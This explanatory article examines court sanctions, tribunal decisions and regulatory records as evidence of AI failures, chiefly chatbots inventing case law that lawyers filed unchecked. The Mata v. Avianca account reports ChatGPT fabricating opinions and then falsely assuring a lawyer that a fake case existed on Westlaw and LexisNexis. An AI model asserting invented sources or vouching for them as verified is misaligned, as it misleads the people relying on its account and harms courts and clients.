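# Court sanctions and regulatory enforcement actions as evidence about AI failures

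## What a legal record can establish about an AI failure

Courts, tribunals and regulators have become a main source of official information about how artificial intelligence fails in use. In the past few years they have fined lawyers for citing court decisions that a chatbot made up, held companies to what their chatbots told customers, settled disputes over automated decisions and overseen recalls of self-driving cars. The record of each case may be a judgment, a sanction order (which penalizes misconduct in a case), a settlement, a complaint, an enforcement letter or a recall. These records often rest on sworn evidence, which news reports rarely do, but they differ greatly in how much they prove.

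In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, in *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), fined a lawyer $1,000 for a motion that cited cases that do not exist. He had drafted it in a hurry to stop a client's removal from the country. The order establishes that the citations were false, that the lawyer used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to draft the motion, and that, by his own admission, he had not fully checked the citations. Seven months earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped bring about his death. Their complaint establishes that they made a grave accusation, which OpenAI had to answer. The accusation may be right, but no judge or jury had decided any part of it when they filed it.

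### From findings down to suspicions

A fact that a court or agency has decided is established is a finding. A fact that only one party asserts is an allegation. What puts one record above another is mostly who decided the facts, and how sure that person had to be. In US practice, with tribunals from other countries added, the order runs roughly like this:

| Record | Who decides | Standard | What remains unproved |
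|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment after trial, or order on admitted facts | Judge or jury | More likely than not in most civil cases; often "clear and convincing" evidence for sanctions | Whatever the legal test did not ask, usually including why the model erred |
| Tribunal decision | Tribunal member, often on written submissions | More likely than not | Technical causes, since the parties seldom bring experts |
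| Agency finding after a contested hearing | Agency officials, with appeal to a court | Usually more likely than not | Points that a court may still overturn |
| Consent order | Agency and company, by agreement | No proof of the facts needed | Every allegation the company has not admitted |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | Judge | Assumes that the complaint's facts are true | Every disputed fact |
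| Complaint | The person or agency that files it | Reasonable inquiry before filing | Everything the defendant disputes |
| Warning letter, subpoena, open investigation | Agency officials | The agency's own view, or mere suspicion | Whether anyone broke the law at all |

Even at the top of this ranking, a single document mixes material of different strengths. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case about military health coverage, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reprimanded a government lawyer whose brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated what real cases had held. Anyone with a law library can check part of this, because the brief cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. The lawyer blamed a clerical slip until the judge questioned him directly on the witness stand, where he admitted that he had saved another file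 over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. Facts that are visible in the text and then conceded under oath are about as well established as a legal record can make them. The court applied the clear and convincing standard, which requires "a firm belief or conviction, without hesitancy".

Other statements in the same order have less support. The lawyer denied knowingly misleading anyone, but the court inferred that he had from his decision to file unchecked AI text and his later evasiveness. The order relies on a press report for its statement that the Justice Department fired him. The court also remarked, without citing technical evidence, that invented authority is now a foreseeable result of asking generative AI for legal analysis. That remark is reasonable, but it reflects a judge's general knowledge and is not a finding about any model.

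The legal test also determines which facts a court finds. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a case in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where a lawyer admitted that ChatGPT had produced seven fabricated citations in her brief. She denied any intent to mislead. The court applied an objective test of conduct, so it could sanction her without deciding whether her denial was true. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit relied on a lawyer's answers to an order to show cause, a court's demand that someone explain why they should not be penalised. It concluded that she had used AI to draft "a substantial portion, if not all" of her brief, but did not determine the exact share, which did not affect the $2,500 sanction.

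Summaries can lose these distinctions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, includes the Fifth Circuit case as *Incident 1453*. The entry's description correctly gives the court's finding, but its title includes both "reportedly" and "purportedly", so someone who reads only the title would mistake an established fact for a rumour.

Tribunals usually apply the same standard of proof as civil courts. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, for example, decides small claims largely online, based on what is more likely than not. But tribunals often have limited evidence, because parties rarely pay for an expert when only a few hundred dollars are at stake. A tribunal may therefore firmly establish what a chatbot told a customer without learning why the chatbot said it. Agencies have more investigators and technical staff, but many of them investigate, bring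 and judge their own cases, so an agency finding deserves more weight once it has survived an appeal.

Consent orders are the easiest records to misread. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue a complaint when its commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law. The company then typically accepts binding terms while neither admitting nor denying the allegations. It may settle because the allegations are true or because fighting them would cost more. Settled orders of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, contain a section of "findings", with a note that they come from the company's settlement offer and bind nobody else. A consent order does prove its own terms, such as a payment or a ban on certain claims. The allegations deserve some weight because agency lawyers have often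 seen internal documents before writing them, but nobody has tested the allegations against a defence.

A ruling on a motion to dismiss often makes headlines of the kind "judge says AI company must face lawsuit". The judge has asked only whether the complaint, if true, would plausibly amount to a legal claim. A dismissal proves equally little in the other direction. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, reviewed 559 US federal court opinions and found that many cases may turn on thresholds such as jurisdiction, standing (whether the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury) or an arbitration clause. Their clearest example is *Force v. Facebook*, where an appeals court held that a federal statute shielding online platforms barred claims about Facebook's recommendation algorithm. Whether the algorithm had contributed to terrorist attacks, as the plaintiffs said, the court never had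 to decide. The opinions are also thin on technology. Leaving aside the 217 about AI as a tool of litigation itself, 136 of the remaining 342 describe the system simply as AI, with no further detail. (GPT-5 did most of the labelling, with human checks on samples.)

Complaints become public before the defendant has answered them. US federal rules require a reasonable inquiry before filing, but plaintiffs may include claims they only expect to find evidence for later. Some complaints quote chat logs at length. A genuine log is much better evidence than the allegations around it, though the plaintiff chose which parts to quote.

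The weakest kinds of record are hard to rank. A warning letter may follow an inspection and so rest on more evidence than a private complaint, but the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, treats its warning letters as informal and advisory. A subpoena proves even less, because an agency may demand information merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law, as the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950).

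### Five places where the failure can lie

A legal record may establish what happened without establishing what caused the failure. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) points out that weaknesses in AI systems often extend beyond the model into data, integration, deployment, human oversight and managers' decisions. For legal records, it is enough to distinguish five places where a failure can originate.

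- Model output: the text, score or classification that the system produces, for instance a citation to a case that does not exist.
- Product design: what the developer, the organisation that builds the system, puts around the model, such as warnings, age limits or links from an answer to its source.
- The deployer's use: the decision of whoever puts the system to work to give it a particular task. A lawyer who drafts with a chatbot is a deployer in this sense, and so is a welfare office that scores claims.
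- The human check: the review that should catch an error before it does harm.
- Claims about the product: what a seller tells customers or investors that the system can do.

A single task can involve several kinds of failure. A lawyer in New Mexico who was appealing a client's murder conviction used ChatGPT to summarize the trial. According to a September 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, he gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and presumed that he would get "a bulletproof summary". The brief he then filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. ChatGPT had produced false output, and the lawyer had carelessly given a general chatbot a whole trial record and relied on the result. He also did not check the result against the transcript, which would have exposed the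 invented witnesses.

The state's supreme court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000 for failing to verify the filing. That places the punishable failure at the human check, but other things may also have failed, and may have mattered more. OpenAI was not on trial, so the justices did not need to consider whether a better product would have tied each statement to a page of the transcript, or whether advertising had encouraged the lawyer's trust. Sanction orders have focused on the human check in this way since *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line between the model's fabrication and the lawyer's decision to file it. Complaints against developers tend to emphasize design, and consumer protection cases the seller's claims. Which of the five a record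 describes therefore depends a good deal on who could bring the case, and against whom.

### Why language models produce false sources

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It adds one token, then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing (pretraining), then adjust it to be useful in conversation (post-training). Neither stage gives the model a catalogue of court decisions to consult. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucination as a model confidently generating an answer that is not true.

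Some such errors are to be expected on statistical grounds, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a true statement with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any model can double as such a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. For a test set of half valid statements and half random errors, they prove that

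error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ, which is normally small after pretraining, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For arbitrary facts there are many more wrong answers than right ones, so |V|/|E| is small too, and a model that cannot tell true from false will write falsehoods. In the paper's example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Case citations are similar. Their format is regular and easy to learn, but the volume and page number cannot be worked out from the dispute, so a fabricated citation (one to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist) can look perfect.

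Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers only as right or wrong. They propose deducting t/(1−t) points for an error, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points. They support this proposal with an argument about incentives, not an experiment with models trained under the new scoring.

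Language models do sometimes answer legal test questions when they should reject all the listed answers. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave six models passages from US court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". The models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

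Many legal products try to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and the model answers from those passages. The documents are real, and the user can open them. But the search may miss the provision that matters, and the model may misread what the search finds. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, found both kinds of error when they tested commercial tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Those two figures may be somewhat too low, because the answer key, compiled by government attorneys, had gaps. The team corrected for the gaps only when scoring STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and its score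 rose from 83% to 92%.

The Westlaw tool answered yes when asked whether Alaska may recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, and it cited unrelated sections of the state's code. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this kind of error, in which a real source does not support the claim attached to it, should be treated as a central form of legal hallucination, along with invented cases. It is also harder to catch, because a clerk can find out in a minute that a case does not exist but has to read a real one to learn that it holds something else.

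## How invented case law reaches a court and is caught

An invented case usually reaches a court after a lawyer or litigant asks a language model for authority, meaning earlier decisions or statutes that support an argument. The model produces a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist, and nobody looks it up before someone signs and files the brief. The opponent or the judge's clerk then searches for the case and cannot find it. The court issues an order to show cause and may impose a sanction.

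### *Mata v. Avianca*, step by step

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) set out each of these steps with dates. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss his suit because he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing.

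Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. The answer contained an argument but no cases, so he followed up with "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

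Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them, and named seven. The two lawyers could still have withdrawn the brief with few consequences. But LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz did read it, and later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get.

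Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. Schwartz prepared an affidavit, which LoDuca signed, attaching eight supposed decisions, six of them written by ChatGPT. It described the attached text as what was available from an unnamed "online database".

Anyone who read the six invented opinions closely would have become suspicious. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly from a federal appeals court, starts as a claim over the death of a man named George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It cites several other cases that do not exist, and its own docket number and its volume and page numbers belong to other cases. Another of the six, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as precedent.

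Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. This was poor evidence, since a model that can invent a case can also invent a confirmation that it exists. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In his first affidavit, he implied that he had asked before filing and that the answer had reassured him. In a later declaration, he wrote that he had asked only after the judge's order to show cause in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the change of story as a sign of bad faith.

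After a hearing in June, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He said the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

### Five kinds of false citation

Most of the problems in *Mata* were citations to cases that did not exist. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) observed that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton University researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in court filings into five types, several of which can occur in one citation.

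- Non-existent citation. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" to a federal court in Nevada. There is no such case.
- Mismatched name. A lawyer suing Colgate-Palmolive in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case.
- Wrong page. The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the point. The Princeton team's own example is really a brief that gave no page numbers at all. The government brief in *Fivehouse*, with its reference to a page after the end of the opinion, fits better.
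- Misquotation. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two Tennessee lawyers repeatedly quoted a sentence about frivolous claims from a case called *Adcock-Ladd*. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the sentence is not in the opinion, which is about how to calculate lawyers' fees.
- Misrepresented holding. A defence lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about how precisely a plaintiff must identify the defamatory words. The opinion contains no such rule.

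Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems can catch these errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of holdings, written by language models and mostly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to legal and web searches, found the most errors. On a held-out part of this material, it caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers.

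Wrong page numbers are the hardest errors to detect by these figures, but according to the paper's conclusion, misrepresented holdings are. The two statements may refer to different kinds of difficulty. Free collections of court opinions often lack the official page numbers, so the software could not check them. A lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw can check a page number in seconds. A misrepresented holding takes longer to check in any database because someone has to read the opinion. The judges in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration appeal, thought that such inaccuracies may prove more dangerous to the profession than invented cases. Some are hard to distinguish from ordinary bad legal reasoning.

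Automated checkers also raise false alarms. About six in ten of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained no planted error. About three-quarters of the flags from Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, were correct, but it found only 63% of the errors. False alarms arise partly because a genuine case may be missing from the free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup on CourtListener, a large free collection, did not return. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter. So a failed search on a free site is weak evidence that a case is invented.

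The search also found more than ten citation slips that human authors had made in the old briefs. A wrong citation therefore doesn't prove that anyone used AI, and a court that wants to know has to ask the person who signed the filing.

### What three appeals courts found in 2026

The appeal in *Fletcher* was itself about sanctions. A trial judge had ordered a law firm to pay about $33,000 for suing without investigating its client's claims, and Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, signed the reply brief in the appeal. Elrod and two colleagues listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in that brief. The quotations were bland and plausible. Hersh attributed one of them, "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", to the US Supreme Court, and another to the opposing side's brief.

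When ordered to explain, Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and asked which versions. She named six sources. The judges could find none of the false quotations on the four free ones, and pointed out that the other two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. She first admitted using AI in this second reply, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges rejected that account too and found that AI had written much of the brief. She had not admitted this, so they inferred it from the kind of errors they found and the failure of every other explanation.

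The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns an AI product made for lawyers. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing a client's sentence in a drug case. The judges first became suspicious because the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI assistant. Howe cited only real authorities in the brief, but the judges could not find three of his quotations in any relevant source. He also wrote that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one.

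Howe admitted all of it and said that a member of his staff had uploaded the trial court documents to CoCounsel for a first draft, that he had then worked on the draft for six hours, and that he had not properly checked the citations. This is good evidence that a specialised legal tool can produce false quotations from real cases. It does not show how the tool produced them, which the judges did not need to know.

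In *LNU* the asylum seekers' lawyers noticed the invented cases before the judges raised them. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the briefs at Mike Sethi's California firm, and Sethi signed them. Neither he nor his colleague William Rounds normally checked the citations. One brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", which do not exist. The government's lawyers did not point this out. Rounds noticed it while preparing for oral argument, and Sethi then asked the court to substitute *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, calling the original citations typographical errors.

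The explanation was hard to believe, because the volume and page numbers were different too. The replacement cases did not support the points for which Sethi had cited the fake ones. At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that it was possible. Both lawyers eventually accepted that AI was the probable source. The judges never identified the tool, but they found the same "Eduardo" citation, with the same volume and page, in a brief that Sethi had filed in another case. The order does not explain the repetition. A chatbot may have produced the citation again, or a brief writer may have copied it from an old file, in which case an invented citation can spread without further use of AI.

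The Ninth Circuit judges wrote that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", and that it makes little difference whether a false citation comes from a machine or from the lawyer's own head. The source does matter for the duty of candour, a lawyer's duty to be truthful with the court. A lawyer who discovers an invented case must tell the court and the other side at once and explain how it got there. Quietly replacing it with a real one is not enough.

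The invented authority did not cause the clients in *Fletcher* or *LNU* to lose their appeals. The Fifth Circuit had already set aside the $33,000 award against Hersh's firm, and the Ninth Circuit granted the asylum seekers' petition. The appeal by Howe's client, however, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. These orders are strongest as evidence of wasted time. They contain little evidence that fake cases have changed results, although a fake case that did so would probably have gone unnoticed.

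### How courts set the penalty

In US federal trial courts, the usual basis for a sanction is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law, which does not include made-up cases, or on a serious argument for changing it. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and after that the judge need only find that the lawyer acted unreasonably. A judge who acts without such a request must find bad faith, at least in the Second Circuit, which includes New York.

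Castel therefore based the sanctions in *Mata* on what the lawyers knew and what they had told him, since sloppy research alone would not have been enough. Schwartz had searched for "Varghese" and failed to find it, but did not say so. LoDuca had obtained extra time by claiming to be on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away.

Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their own proceedings, but they generally must find bad faith to use it. Appeals courts can add their own rules. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits relied on one covering "conduct unbecoming" a member of the bar. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit used Rule 38, which deals with frivolous appeals, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had considered a special rule requiring anyone filing a brief to certify that a human had checked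 any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea because the existing rules already required accuracy.

Professional discipline is a separate process in which a state's bar authorities and highest court decide whether a lawyer may keep practising. It often covers conduct in several cases. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Wilson had cited four invented cases in a suit against the city. When a federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases and admitted using AI only when the judge asked her directly.

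That judge fined her $7,500, and she had paid none of it by the time of her disciplinary hearing. Her suspension was not for the four fake citations alone. The bar's complaint covered five client matters, and in one of them, a dispute over a roof, her former clients had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

Candour matters so much in these cases partly because lying to a court is a separate offence, often worse than the earlier careless filing. While the lawyer denies the problem, the judge and the opponent also have to keep searching for cases that do not exist. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming, and the Ninth Circuit attributed the severity of its penalty in *LNU* to the lawyers' repeated lack of candour. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the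 penalty was $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court.

Some outcomes are mild. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge in San Jose refused to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly invented citation because the lawyer had promptly corrected her brief. *Geddes v. Loancare USA* (2026) describes another California case, *Tercero*, in which a lawyer with two dozen defective citations paid $1,500.

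| Case | Defective citations | Response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose employment case | One alleged invented case | Prompt correction | None for the citation |
| *Tercero* | 2 invented cases, 10 cases without the quoted words, 12 that did not support the point | Cited late nights and caring duties | $1,500 |
| *Farris* | 3 false quotations, 2 misstated holdings | Full admission | Removal from the case, no pay for the appeal |
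| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations, 5 other misstatements | Evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Mata* | 6 invented opinions, among other errors | No admission for ten weeks after the airline's reply | $5,000, shared |
| *LNU* | 2 invented cases, 3 misquotations, 2 misstated cases; 5 invented citations in other briefs | Claimed typing errors, denied using AI | $2,500 each, six-month suspension |

Six cases are too few to establish a formula, and the judges also considered other factors, such as Hersh's earlier sanction for reckless conduct in another case. Still, the number of errors predicts the penalty poorly. *Tercero* had more errors than *LNU* but ended with a modest fine. In *Fivehouse*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina thought the government lawyer's conduct would ordinarily call for serious sanctions, but it limited the sanction to a public reprimand because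 of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

The largest sum has an even looser connection with the model's errors. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, two lawyers had to pay about $110,000 after three briefs cited 15 invented cases. The magistrate judge called it "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", the ABA Journal reported. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, breaks down the total in its summary of the orders, *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). Only $15,500 was for the errors themselves, at $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations, rates that Oregon's state appeals court had set a few days earlier. The remaining $94,704 went towards the opponents' legal fees, so it reflects how long their lawyers worked and what they charged.

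The judge thought that fixed penalties alone might not deter anyone, because a lawyer could decide that $500 per fake case was worth paying to have a chatbot do the research. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. After the invented cases were discovered, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer had deleted them but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, which the judge called an attempted "coverup". The judge thought the client herself had probably used the AI, and the lawyer has since told the court that he never used it. As of October 2026, Vaquill AI had found no larger penalty for an American case in the best-known database of such decisions. Its account of the orders does not name any AI product.

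A lawyer's conduct can also harm clients in other ways. Rule 11 does not allow a judge to fine clients for their lawyer's legal arguments, but they can lose the case. Steven Feldman, who was defending a company in a trademark suit in New York, filed false citations three times. Some of the later ones were in his answer to the order to show cause, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence.

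Courts can also sanction supervisors. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge fined Lenden Webb, a California lawyer, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed fabricated citations.

### When opponents, judges and experts miss it

All these cases came to light because someone looked up a citation or noticed a strange file name. Usually the opponent has the strongest reason to look, since exposing a fake citation is an easy way to discredit the other side. That safeguard disappears when both sides file citations that AI has invented, as happened in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

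Judges and their staff make the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) notes that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, called out two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. They were Julien Neals of New Jersey, who withdrew an opinion in a securities case, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who withdrew and replaced an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education. In letters to Grassley, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

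Lawyers in the two cases spotted the errors, but a party cannot use an order to show cause to make a judge explain a mistake. The public learned how the mistakes happened largely because a senator asked. The explanations came from the judges themselves, and nobody tested them under oath.

In many American courts, the winning side drafts the order and the judge signs it, so an invented citation can easily end up in a ruling. In *Payne v. State* (2026), a Georgia case, neither a prosecutor nor the trial court caught false citations. A Quebec court has annulled an arbitral award, the private equivalent of a judgment, in which the arbitrator made the same kind of mistake.

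Models invent academic papers as well as cases, and these can reach a court through expert witnesses. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. It cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting and had overlooked the citations it made up. He stood by his conclusions, but in January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and did not let the state file a corrected one. Hancock had signed the original under penalty of perjury, and the judge said the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court.

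An invented case has even reached the databases that lawyers use to check whether a case is real. Castel had attached the text of "Varghese" to his order in *Mata* as a warning, with a watermark against citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and LexisNexis both initially loaded the full text with the order and linked the citations in it, some of which were also fake. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image of it, which a text search would not find.

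## What the number of citation cases shows

Judges and reporters usually take their figures on how common invented citations are from one list. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations in court were a real problem and could find little data. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He collects them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easiest to get.

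To be included in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and the court or tribunal must have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use remained an unconfirmed allegation, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to count all the fake citations in court filings, which he says must be a larger number.

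Each row gives the court, the date, who used the AI, which tool, what kinds of false material the court found, the outcome and any fine. The row for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. Other rows give much less detail. One concerns an unnamed case in Manchester that the *Law Society Gazette* reported in May 2023, and Charlotin notes that there may be no formal decision. In another, an Australian appeal court wrote that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with help from "an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT". One of the earliest rows involves no fake case law. In April 2023 Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer who had submitted a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

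The list therefore counts decisions, and many of them impose no penalty. Charlotin's row for *Cocco v. Palmieri*, a Pennsylvania case from May 2026, lists one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones, but no sanction. Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026 and counted 587 American rows involving lawyers. Only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a sum of more than one dollar, with a median of $3,000. Some of those sums are the other side's legal fees. The remaining rows include warnings and orders to show cause. Vaquill's breakdown is a company's own tally, so anyone who relies on it should repeat the count, but its worldwide total of 2,184 falls between Charlotin's totals for May and November.

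### Who appears in the list, and with which tool

By Vaquill's count, self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American rows in the list, or 59%. This share is easy to miss in a headline total. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) expressed disbelief that the Fifth Circuit, in its February 2026 order in *Fletcher*, put the number of cases involving American lawyers at only 239. The figure was right, and the much larger totals in circulation covered every country and every kind of litigant.

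A separate British list has a similar mix. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of his 100 entries as involving self-represented litigants and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. Employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as tax and benefits, account for 45% of his entries, and people often appear in these tribunals without a lawyer anyway.

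There is reason to think self-represented litigants have a higher error rate than lawyers. As Liu and colleagues point out, they cannot search the commercial databases, and courts have found that they often do not know a chatbot can invent a case. But comparing the two rates would require knowing how many filings each group writes with AI, and the list contains only the filings that went wrong.

The rows are even less informative about products. Of the 587 lawyer rows Vaquill counted, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Only 117, a fifth, name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Judges seldom need to know which tool a lawyer used. The named tools include some that few people would think of as legal research tools. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents*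 (2026) found Grammarly, a writing assistant, among them, and took this as a sign that even automated proofreading carries some risk.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's data in October 2025. She kept the American cases that involved lawyers or paralegals, removed a duplicate and two mislabelled cases, and read the court orders in the remaining 114. She then looked up the size of each firm, sometimes guessing whether a lawyer worked alone. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, so 90% were small. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases, and it was ChatGPT in 18 of them.

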